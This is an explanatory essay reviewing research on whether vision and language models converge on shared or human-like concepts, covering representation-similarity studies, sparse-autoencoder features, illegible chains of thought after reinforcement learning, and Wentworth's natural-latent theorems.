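The agreement that survives may not be local, because near neighbours in a small collection mostly reflect broad categories. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million pictures, the near-neighbour score between a vision model, DINOv2, and a language model, OpenLLaMA, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so models that take the same kind of input agree about fine detail.

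When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection's size, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable as the collection grew. Longer captions increased agreement until they reached 100 to 250 words, when it levelled off well below the agreement between two vision models. Missing detail in the captions is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The trend with ability also weakened in newer models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, those with higher scores on knowledge and reasoning tests no longer matched vision models more closely. The trend partly continued on tests closer to predicting the next word.

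### Does the correction remove too much?

Unlike the near-neighbour measures that Gröger and colleagues compared it with, CKA covers the whole collection and depends on exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences by linking all the pictures into a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that still connects everything. Even after the correction, stronger models agreed more about which links belong in the tree. When a shared link also had to have a similar length in both models, the trend flattened. The paper concludes that models converge on which things are related across the whole collection, but much less on distances.

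In an October 2026 reply, Shi and colleagues doubt that the tree adds much. About 88% of the shared links in their data joined a picture to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the near-neighbour score.

Their main objection is to correcting the best match over all layers. Suppose two models match best in their middle layers, with a score of 0.50 where chance would give 0.10. If their last layers use many more directions and have a chance level of 0.40, the threshold will be near 0.40, and the correction will remove most of the match in the middle layers. If larger models in a family have more layers with high chance levels, their corrected scores can fall even though their middle layers match as well as before.

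Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The table shows the correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with vision models.

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they chose the layers in advance, either the middle or the last, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families. They conclude that convergence across the whole collection "remains open". That seems right, though their evidence for it is limited because they tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA.

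Huh and colleagues clip unusually large activations before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for the middle layers of BLOOMZ, both trends reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for near neighbours. This is worrying for everyone in the dispute, because even the trend that survived the correction can depend on a minor choice in preparing the data, at least in the BLOOMZ family.

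### Untrained language models are alike too

A high similarity score is evidence of convergence only if training produced the similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems, then compared versions of the same models with random weights. The average similarity, measured by CKA, was 0.612 for the trained models and 0.864 for the untrained ones. Near-neighbour scores, which width hardly affects, were also higher for the untrained models, at 0.592 versus 0.435.

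All these models are transformers, and Usama and Chang attribute much of their similarity to this shared design. Even an untrained transformer mixes the words of its input, so problems with similar wording probably get similar representations in all the models. Training then seems to make the models less similar. This is compatible with Huh and colleagues' claim that strong trained models are more alike than weak trained ones. But researchers can't infer much about what two language models learned from a high similarity score unless they compare it with the score before training.

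The trained models also resembled one another more on problems that most of them got wrong (a CKA score of 0.897) than on those most of them got right (0.830). Mathematics was an exception, perhaps because there are few correct ways to do a calculation. The models were much more alike in the layers before information about the answer's correctness appeared (0.875) than in later layers (0.274). They appear to take in a problem in similar ways and then process it differently. The scores are uncorrected and some are based on only about 200 problems, so the differences between them are more informative than their absolute values.

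Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest that networks would agree on neighbours but not on distances if they assigned each thing the same attributes, such as "furry" and "four-legged" for a dog, but weighted them differently. Things that share many attributes would be neighbours in every network, while the exact distances would depend on the weights. In support, they used sparse autoencoders to split representations into separate features, and found that different models often agreed more on these features than on the original representations. They also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than about rare ones, as one would expect if each network has to estimate a word's attributes from limited examples.

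### Are the shared concepts human ones?

Networks could agree on attributes that mean nothing to people. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, tested this on 162 vision models with a method similar to the earlier analysis of VGG-16. They gave every model 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object and built a table $S$ of how similar the photographs were for that model. They then looked for 50 dimensions that reproduce the table:

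$$S \approx W W^{\mathsf T}, \qquad W \ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ is a dimension, with one value for every photograph.

To measure how widely models share a dimension $w$, the researchers matched the 50 dimensions of each model one to one with those of every other model. They then averaged how well $w$ agreed with its partners $w'_m$ in the 161 other models:

$$u(w) = \frac{1}{161} \sum_{m} \cos^2(w, w'_m)$$

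After a shuffling correction like the one Gröger and colleagues used, scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on a single model typically agree at about 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions were far from identical across models. Untrained vision networks scored near the bottom, so the similarity here comes from training, unlike much of the similarity that Usama and Chang found between language models.

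The researchers showed people the 64 photographs with the highest values on each of 1,059 representative dimensions and asked whether the photographs had in common a kind of object or idea, a visual appearance, both, or neither. People saw nothing in common among the photographs for 78% of the least shared dimensions and 4% of the most shared ones. For about 80% of the most shared dimensions, they saw a common kind of object or idea, sometimes along with a common appearance.

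Shared dimensions also matched human judgements better. Mahner and colleagues split each model's dimensions into a more shared half and a less shared half, and used each half to predict people's choices in the odd-one-out test. The more shared half predicted 42% of choices correctly and the less shared half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. The advantage is modest, and both figures are well below the noise ceiling of about 68% that Avitan and Golan estimated. The more shared half also better predicted the activity of neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex.

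In this study, then, convergence, legibility and similarity to humans go together. But neither a model's size nor its accuracy on ImageNet predicted how widely other models shared its dimensions, with correlations of 0.08 and −0.04. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that networks converge as they get stronger. The discrepancy may be partly because Huh and colleagues ranked models by a wide range of tasks, while ImageNet accuracy measures only one. Among networks of a single design, those trained to recognise objects and scenes had more widely shared dimensions than those trained on low-level tasks such as removing noise from pictures.

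The less widely shared dimensions were just as important to the models that had them. The researchers removed one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the rest reproduced the similarity table. The size of this drop had almost no relation to how widely other models shared the removed dimension (a correlation of 0.01). Someone who understood only the shared dimensions would therefore miss much of how a model groups pictures.

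The choice of models and pictures probably makes the overlap with people look larger than it is. Engineers built these models for tasks people care about, and the photographs show everyday objects people have names for. Fifty broad dimensions are also unlikely to capture faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues found that separate networks pick up the same faint pixel patterns, which people hardly use, so networks can share features that are not human.

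### Beyond human level

Mahner and colleagues found few dimensions that many models share but people cannot interpret. One would expect more of them if strong networks were already converging on alien concepts, so this is mild evidence against widespread alien concepts in current vision models, at least for broad distinctions between everyday objects. It is much weaker evidence about systems that surpass people across many tasks, since vision models can do only a small part of what people can.

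Even if the Platonic hypothesis is right, such systems might not keep human concepts. The hypothesis is that networks are approaching the statistics of the world, and human concepts are presumably only a rough summary of those statistics. Networks that start far from both would become more human-like as they improve, but could then move past human concepts as they get closer to the statistics themselves. Olah guessed at this rise and fall in similarity. If it happens, networks could keep converging with each other while their concepts become less like people's.

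Huh and colleagues also caution that developers often try to imitate human reasoning and performance, which could pull networks towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. A system that learns mainly from its own experience would be under less of this pressure. Their argument also covers only systems that are good at many tasks. A program that predicts protein structures may share little with one that keeps a car in its lane, and each might work best with representations that suit only its own task. Many superhuman systems so far have been narrow in this way. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) also points out that researchers have barely tested for convergence in models that predict the effects of actions.

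Two advanced systems could agree on a concept and both be wrong. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the measured convergence may reflect spurious correlations rather than a shared understanding of reality. Systems trained on the same internet data could learn the same errors, and the language models that Usama and Chang studied were most alike on problems they got wrong. An inspector who used one system to check another's concepts could therefore miss errors that both share.

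Convergence would still be useful to inspectors, because what they learned about one system would help them understand the next. How much it helped would depend on which concepts the systems share. Vision and language models match mainly on broad categories, and language models match text-embedding models least on rare words. If superhuman ability depends on fine distinctions and unusual cases, the concepts behind it may be the ones that systems share least.

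## Do language models think in human concepts?

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. People wrote most of this text, so a language model seems more likely than an image classifier to learn the categories people use. The text also covers concepts that are hard to photograph, such as sarcasm or bugs in computer programs. Researchers have looked for these concepts inside the models and have also given models the same judgement tasks as people.

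### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Olah thought superposition was the main reason language models are hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo it. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, including Olah, tried them on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model.

They recorded the model's activity halfway through its layers, which gave them a representation $x$ of each token it read. The autoencoder first computes how active each of its features is:

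$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

It then tries to rebuild the original activity by adding up the features' directions $d_i$, each in proportion to how active the feature is:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts $w_i$, $b_i$, $c$ and $d_i$ to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert$$

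The first term is the error in reconstructing the activity. The second is a penalty for every active feature, which pushes the autoencoder to represent each token with only a few of them. Nothing in the formula refers to human concepts, so researchers don't specify which features the autoencoder should learn.

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

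### What the features in Claude 3 Sonnet did

One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese and Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

A more abstract feature responded to errors in code. It was active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. Turning it up made the model produce an error message for a program that had no error. Turning it down on a faulty program made the model give the output the program would have produced without the fault.

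Another feature responded to functions that add numbers, including functions that add only by calling another function. The researchers amplified this feature while the model predicted the output of a program that multiplies 1 by 2, and the model's answer changed from 2 to 3. These experiments come close to meeting the stricter test for concepts, in which changing a feature changes what the network does with the concept.

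Few of these features correspond to single neurons. For 82% of the features in the smallest autoencoder, the most correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. Randomly chosen features were also easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons, which typically responded to several unrelated things. This supports Olah's suspicion about superposition.

The list of features was far from complete, though. The rebuilt activity failed to capture up to 35% of the variation in the original. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were never active in a test on 10 million tokens. Claude could name all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

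Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text. Templeton and colleagues estimate that finding a separate feature for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take around a billion working features. An autoencoder could therefore easily miss an alien concept, because people have no word for it and may rarely write about the things it covers.

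The size of the autoencoder also affects how finely it divides concepts, so the number of features found in a model depends partly on the tool. The smallest autoencoder had a single San Francisco feature, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven.

### Coffee and coffins

Researchers cannot check millions of features by hand, so they usually have another language model read the texts that activate a feature and write a label for it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tested how far such labels can be trusted. It used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, and public autoencoders with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers.

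Many features worked as Anthropic's results would lead one to expect. A coffee feature in layer 18 responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers turned it up, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. But other features did not fit their labels:

| Label | What activated the feature |
|---|---|
| "references to coffee" | The letters "coff", including in "coffin" |
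| "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" | The letters "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | The word "exposure", including in photography |
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | Words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not "coffee" by itself |
| "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" | Almost 97% of all tokens |

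The first three resemble Olah's floppy-ear neuron in that the label is wrong but the feature is understandable. But nobody knows what the climate feature does. Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand, so they can't say how common such failures are. Larger autoencoders might also separate some of the mixtures.

Labeling a feature only by what activates it leaves out what the feature does. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) therefore sets two conditions for a part of a network to represent a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and it must play the concept's role. For example, a part that represents addition should be active whenever the network adds, and removing it should stop the network from doing sums it could do before.

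The second condition can show that a label is wrong. Ronge and colleagues gave the model a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, which it normally completed with "coffin". With the "coff" feature turned down, the model avoided that word and used related ones such as "casket". The feature affected the model's use of a string of letters, which was also what activated it.

In other cases, what activated a feature did not match the feature's effect on the model's output. Slightly amplifying a feature for tennis changed the sport the model named as its favourite from baseball to soccer, and only stronger amplification produced tennis. A feature labelled as being about pigeons was activated by the words "Racing Pigeon", but it made the model give the American robin as an example of a bird.

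Templeton and colleagues checked what role their best-known features play in the model, but found it hard to measure whether a feature responds to every instance of its concept. Without that measurement, a feature that passes the other checks might still cover only part of the concept it is named after.

### An unfamiliar way to add

A model can also use familiar concepts in a way people are not taught. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. At school, people learn to add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1 and add the tens. The model instead worked along two paths at once. One estimated that the sum was in the low nineties. The other worked out only that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5, and the model combined the two results to get 95.

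When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1. It had presumably learned that explanation from human text, whereas it learned to add by being trained to predict the next token. A test based on the model's answer or its explanation would have shown a perfect match with the human method. The model's actual method differs from the usual human one but is still highly legible, because its parts, rounding numbers and noticing last digits, are things people also do.

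### Which object is the odd one out?

A language model can take the odd-one-out test in much the same way as a person, so researchers can study its concepts without looking inside it. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave two models the questions that people had answered for the THINGS dataset. ChatGPT-3.5 received a name and a short description of each object, and Gemini Pro Vision received photographs.

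From each model's choices the researchers derived 66 dimensions, to match the 66 they had for people.

| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices the dimensions predict (%) | 56.7 | 63.4 | 64.1 |
| Noise ceiling (%) | 65.1 | 73.8 | 67.2 |
| Dimensions that are easy to interpret | 60 | 57 | 62 |
| Dimensions that match a human one | 31 | 42 | |

The first two rows show how well the dimensions describe each system's own choices. Only the last row measures agreement with people, and it shows a substantial overlap. But a dimension counted as a match if its correlation with a human one was above 0.4, which is a low bar because at that level one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other.

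All three systems had dimensions for animals, food and vehicles. People also had dimensions for red, white and black, which both models lacked. The models had narrower categories, such as livestock, headwear and frozen treats, which are ordinary human concepts that people gave less weight in this test. ChatGPT-3.5 differed from people partly because the object descriptions often left out colour. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) also found that a later text model, Llama 3 70B, differed from people on visual dimensions.

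A model's answers may look more human than its representations. Du and colleagues compared the two in Qwen2-VL, an open model that handles pictures and text. Similarities based on its answers correlated with people's at 0.70, while those computed from its internal activity correlated at 0.42. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the activity came from the part that processes images, while the answers also drew on the part that processes language. For the text model Llama 3.1, the correlations were 0.51 for answers and 0.49 for internal activity.

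### Robins and penguins

Human categories have an internal structure as well as boundaries. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models capture both the boundaries and the internal structure. It compared the representations of more than 40 models with data from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s, which covered 1,049 items in 34 categories.

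To compare category boundaries, they used k-means, a standard clustering procedure, to sort each model's representations into groups of similar items. They scored the overlap with human categories from 0 for chance to 1 for identical groups. The models typically reached about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, which equalled or beat models a hundred times its size. The comparison across models therefore showed no sign of the rise with capability that Olah's curve predicts. Within one model, OLMo-7B, the overlap rose from almost zero to about 0.45 early in training and then improved slowly.

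The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's representation was to that of its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared this with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT. These figures come from the models' input layer, where a word has the same representation in every sentence. The layers that best separated the categories generally did even worse. However, closeness to a single word is a crude measure of typicality, and a model might store information about typicality in some other way.

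Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress the world more than people do. They score a set of categories by adding two costs. The first is the number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is:

$$I = \log_2 n - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{c} n_c \log_2 n_c$$

Here $n$ is the number of items and $n_c$ is the number in category $c$. The first term is 1 bit for eight animals in two groups of four, and 3 bits for eight animals in eight separate groups. The second term is the average squared distance between an item's representation and the centre of its category, so it is low when the members of each category are close together. A low total means a compact set of categories with similar members. The models' groups had lower totals than the human categories in every comparison.

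The researchers suggest that people accept less efficient categories because they need them for flexible reasoning. That may be so, but the method favours the models. K-means groups items that are close together in the model's own representations, which lowers the second part of the total. Human categories had no such advantage. A model's total also did not predict its score on a broad test of knowledge, so there is no sign that compressing more makes a model more capable.

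A model's categories may change with the task used to test them. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared the results of different tasks, such as listing an object's properties and choosing which of two words is closer to a third. According to *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025), it found that people's conceptual structure stayed consistent across tasks, while the models' varied. Those models are now old, but the result is a reason not to treat a single test as a measure of a model's concepts.

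### Imitation or convergence?

Imitation could explain all these matches. People's writing is full of their categories, so a model could learn to group animals together because people do, without independently finding the same structure in the world. The matches would then be no evidence that different minds converge on the same concepts.

Du and colleagues' test of ChatGPT-3.5 is especially open to this objection. The model read descriptions from sources such as WordNet and Wikipedia, whose definitions usually name an object's category. Memorised answers are less of a worry for the 1970s experiments, because Shani and colleagues were the first to put the data from those experiments into machine-readable form.

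If the match comes from text, it should be weakest where text is least informative. Xu, Peng and colleagues tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), using ratings of about 4,442 words. They asked four models to rate, for example, how exciting a flower is, how much people experience it by smell, and how much they use the torso in dealing with it. They then checked whether a model's ratings matched a person's less closely than another person's ratings did.

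Language models showed no shortfall in how closely they matched people in 16 of 28 comparisons on emotion, imagery and similar qualities, 4 of 24 on the senses, and 2 of 20 on bodily movement. Models that had also learned from images were closer to people on visual qualities.

Imitation and convergence both predict this result. Even a mind that is good at finding the right abstractions has little information from which to form a concept of smell if it has never smelled anything. The result still shows that the match depends on the kind of data a model learns from, and that text alone doesn't supply all of what people mean by a word.

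Systems that never learned from text are a better test, but the evidence from them is mixed. Du and colleagues found that SimCLR, a vision model trained without labels or captions, had very few dimensions based on meaning. Mahner and colleagues, however, found that vision models with more widely shared dimensions predicted people's choices better, with a correlation of 0.76. Copying from text can't fully explain that result, although many vision models learn from labels that people wrote. Game-playing programs trained without any human data avoid this human influence more fully.

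The reason a language model's concepts match human ones may not matter to someone inspecting a current model, but it matters much more for predictions about future systems. If a model has some concepts only because they help it predict human text, it might lose them when training rewards something else.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Many recent models are trained with reinforcement learning to solve problems. The model writes out its reasoning (a chain of thought) and gives an answer, and training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely. In its simplest form, the reward depends only on the final answer, so nothing encourages the model to keep its reasoning readable.

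Some models produce very strange reasoning. *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes OpenAI's o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces a passage by GPT-5 that includes the line "Ear illusions" between fragments of ordinary planning.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) is the most systematic survey and covers 14 models. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, along with another model called QwQ, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave clear final answers. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Removing the illegible parts considerably reduced performance, so they seem to help the model. They might carry meaning that people can't read, or they might help because each extra token gives the model another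 round of computation.

Part of this effect may come from how companies run the models. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated Jose's test of R1 on difficult science questions and changed only the company that hosted the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. In the original test, 29.4% of answers scored above 7, and in the new one none scored above 5. Because the result varies this much with the host, it is weak evidence about R1's concepts.

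Sullivan and Koller ask whether reinforcement learning by itself allows a model's language to drift away from people's. They define drift as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $P$ is the probability that people would write a given chain of reasoning and answer for problem $x$, and $\pi$ is the probability that the model would. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is large when the model almost never writes things that people often write. Sullivan and Koller prove that drift has a fixed upper limit when a model learns by imitating a fixed set of examples. When only the final answer earns a reward, drift has no limit, because the reasoning can change in any way without reducing the reward.

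They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the best reward a model can reach, and take this to suggest that developers can't keep reasoning readable without losing performance. The theorem doesn't establish that, because drift as they define it also depends on how often the model answers correctly. Suppose that people answer a problem correctly half the time, and that a model always writes clear English. If the model's chance of a wrong answer is 1 in 1,000, its answers alone contribute about 2.8 to the drift. At 1 in a million, they contribute about 6.2, and the figure grows without limit as mistakes become rarer, even though every sentence remains readable.

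However, there is some practical evidence of a trade-off between readability and performance. DeepSeek-R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese as it reasoned, and penalizing this made its text easier to read but reduced its performance. Bilingual people also switch languages, so the behavior is not especially alien.

A language model's wording can become odd while its concepts stay ordinary. Sullivan and Koller give an example in the style of Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. *The unintelligibility is ours* argues similarly that o3's odd phrases are probably habits that nothing in training discouraged, rather than a more efficient code. Such a code would hardly repeat the same word several times in a row.

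Sullivan and Koller's experiments fit this view. When the task was new to the model, so that it could not rely on methods it had already learned, drift was greater under reinforcement learning than under imitation. Yet separate training runs that began with the same model and problems produced different ways of writing. If training were leading the models to the same superior concepts, we would expect their writing to be more alike. The differences also make monitoring harder, because a model may be unable to follow the reasoning of another model trained on the same tasks.

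## Why would different minds arrive at the same abstractions?

If language models have human concepts only because they learned from human text, later systems might lose them. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a reason to expect a match that doesn't depend on imitation. His natural abstraction hypothesis, which he set out in 2021, holds that the physical world makes some concepts much more useful than others, so that very different minds end up with them. He divides it into three claims:

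- For most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it.
- People use these summaries in everyday thought and language.
- Many kinds of mind learn and use approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth regards the claims about the world and about people as empirical. He hopes to prove theorems about the convergence of minds, but expects to need experiments there too.

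### What matters at a distance

When balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, a tiny error in the angle of one ball grows with every collision, so after a while nobody can predict where any ball will be. But the total energy, the number of balls and the size of the box stay the same. Someone who returns an hour later can still use those few numbers, but not the old positions. Distance has a similar effect. A spinning gear contains a vast number of jostling atoms, but only its rotation affects the gears further along.

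*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) applies this to minds with the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse has to know where the cat is and which way it is moving. It can ignore the movement of each hair, because noise quickly wipes out any effect a hair might have on the mouse. An animal with quite different goals would also do well to track the cat's position and ignore its hairs. If most minds need to predict similar things, and few summaries are good for predicting them, most minds should use similar summaries.

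Wentworth tested the claim about the world on a large random network of variables that influence their neighbours. He took two groups of 110 variables that were far apart in the network and found that between 3 and 10 numbers captured the information one group carried about the other. This result fits the claim, but the experiment couldn't test whether such summaries are the ones people use, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network.

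How children learn words is some evidence that people start with similar candidate categories. A child can learn what "dog" means from a handful of examples, although countless other categories would fit the same examples, so the child must have ruled out nearly all of them before hearing the word. But human brains are very similar, so this is only weak evidence about other kinds of mind. Comparisons between animals are slightly better evidence. Fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to edges at a particular angle, though the arrangement of these neurons varies a good deal between species.

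### Natural latents

Two models of the world can make exactly the same predictions and have completely different internal workings, so agreement about what will happen doesn't guarantee shared concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous, and a mathematical version of the hypothesis has to deal with it. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out what else is necessary for shared concepts. Their theorem concerns latent variables, which are quantities a model uses to explain its observations without observing them directly, such as the bias of a coin.

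*Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an informal introduction, illustrates the idea with an art project. Alice draws a picture of random green and purple lines and sends Bob only the green ones. Bob adds random purple lines of his own. The two pictures share only the green lines, which anyone can identify from either picture.

In the general case, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the world and $\Lambda$ a latent variable. Mediation requires that $\Lambda$ account for everything the parts reveal about each other. For someone who already knows $\Lambda$, seeing one part gives no further information about the other:

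$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

Redundancy requires that either part be enough to work out $\Lambda$:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \epsilon$$

Here $H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$ is the average number of bits about $\Lambda$ that remain unknown to someone who has seen $X_1$, and $\epsilon$ is a small allowance for error. A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions.

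Temperature is the standard example. In a sealed container of gas that has settled down, measuring one chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature of every other chunk. Once the temperature is known, the motions of the molecules in one chunk provide almost no further information about the motions in a distant one.

### A coin with two possible biases

Suppose a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, so there is exactly 1 bit to learn about its bias. Two observers each see a separate batch of flips. Mediation holds for batches of any size, because once the bias is known, seeing one batch doesn't help predict the other.

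Redundancy depends on the size of the batches. If an observer sees one flip and it comes up heads, the bias is 0.8 with probability 0.8 and 0.2 with probability 0.2. The remaining uncertainty is

$$-0.8 \log_2 0.8 - 0.2 \log_2 0.2 \approx 0.72 \text{ bits}$$

and it is the same after tails. Larger batches soon settle the matter:

| Flips in each batch | Average uncertainty left about the bias (bits) |
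|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.065 |
| 100 | less than 0.000001 |

An observer who saw 100 flips would be in doubt about the bias only if about half were heads, which almost never happens with this coin. The bias is therefore very close to being a natural latent between batches of 100 flips, but not between single flips. Similarly, the speed of one gas molecule is poor evidence of the gas's temperature, but a chunk of gas with billions of molecules leaves almost no doubt about it.

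### The translation theorem

Now suppose that Alice and Bob each have a model of $X_1$ and $X_2$, with latents $\Lambda_A$ and $\Lambda_B$. They make the same predictions about the two parts, and each latent satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it, whatever Bob's latent happens to be:

$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

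The error $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ measures how far Bob's latent falls short of perfect mediation, and $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ how far Alice's falls short of perfect redundancy. When both are zero, the argument is short:

1. Because Alice's latent is redundant, she can calculate it from either part. So $\Lambda_A = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.
2. Because Bob's latent is a mediator, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once $\Lambda_B$ is known. Then $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too.
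3. But $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are the same quantity, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it never varies.
4. So for any given value of $\Lambda_B$, Alice's latent has only one possible value, and anyone who knows $\Lambda_B$ can work it out.

Alice can get this guarantee only with a natural latent. Bob could use the whole of $X_1$ as his latent, since it accounts for everything $X_1$ and $X_2$ share, or the whole of $X_2$ for the same reason. For Alice's latent to follow from Bob's in both cases, each part alone must determine hers, which is the redundancy condition. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same parts, each latent determines the other, as a temperature in Celsius determines the temperature in Fahrenheit.

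With batches of 100 flips, the theorem guarantees that any latent Bob uses to explain the link between the batches leaves at most two millionths of a bit of uncertainty about the bias. With single flips, the bound is 1.44 bits, which guarantees nothing because there is only 1 bit to know. Translation can fail in that case. For example, if Bob's latent is the result of the first flip, he is still missing 0.72 bits about the bias.

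Wentworth and Lorell's own, less tidy example uses a coin that can have any bias from 0 to 1, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The two batches nearly always have the same majority result. Knowing one batch's majority leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's, mainly because the coin might be almost fair. But the majority result doesn't mediate, because two mostly-heads batches can also have similar proportions of heads, such as about 90% each. The exact bias does mediate, since it would explain all of the resemblance, but it can't be read off exactly. Even 1,000 flips reveal it only to within about 0.03 when the coin is nearly fair.

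This is a gap in the theory, because many scientific quantities vary continuously. A looser kind of natural latent only requires the parts to give roughly the same evidence, but it has weaker guarantees. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that wherever a looser one exists, a strict one does too. An update to the online version of *Natural Latents* reports that the proof had a fatal flaw and that the problem is still open.

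### From the theorem to real concepts

Plenty of related things have no natural latent between them. The heights of a father and his adult son are correlated, but you can't calculate exactly what they have in common from either one alone. An exact natural latent exists only if the two parts obey some strict constraint, such as having the same temperature, and are otherwise independent. Outside physics, people have mostly argued for natural latents informally. For instance, *Natural Latents: The Concepts* proposes that the general properties of dogs are a natural latent between individual dogs. That seems plausible for large groups of dogs, for the same reason it works for large batches of coin flips. It seems less plausible for "justice", since what people mean by the word probably depends on human social instincts and the history of particular societies.

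Even where a natural latent exists, the theorem doesn't show that training will produce a concept of it. Suppose Bob memorises all 100 flips in the first batch. His latent determines the bias, so it satisfies the theorem, but he may never have thought of the coin as biased. A network could likewise contain the information in a natural latent without having a feature for it. Wentworth and Lorell give two reasonable but informal arguments that efficient systems would use natural latents, though neither proves that neural networks will. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains what the parts share, so a system with limited room to pass information along should tend to use it. It is also the largest summary that every part contains, so it should be useful to a system that can't rely on any single input.

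The theorem also treats a summary as a single block. Two patches of a spinning gear share both its rotation speed $\omega$ and its temperature $T$, so the natural latent between them contains both. Alice might store $\omega$ and $T$ separately, while Bob stores $\omega T$ and $\omega / T$. Each can calculate the other's numbers exactly, but Bob has no concept of speed or temperature, and a person inspecting his features one by one would find them baffling. The translation theorem doesn't rule this out, but Chan, Lang and Jenner identify a separate claim in Wentworth's work that would, namely that the abstractions minds use form a roughly discrete set, without a continuous range of blends in between.

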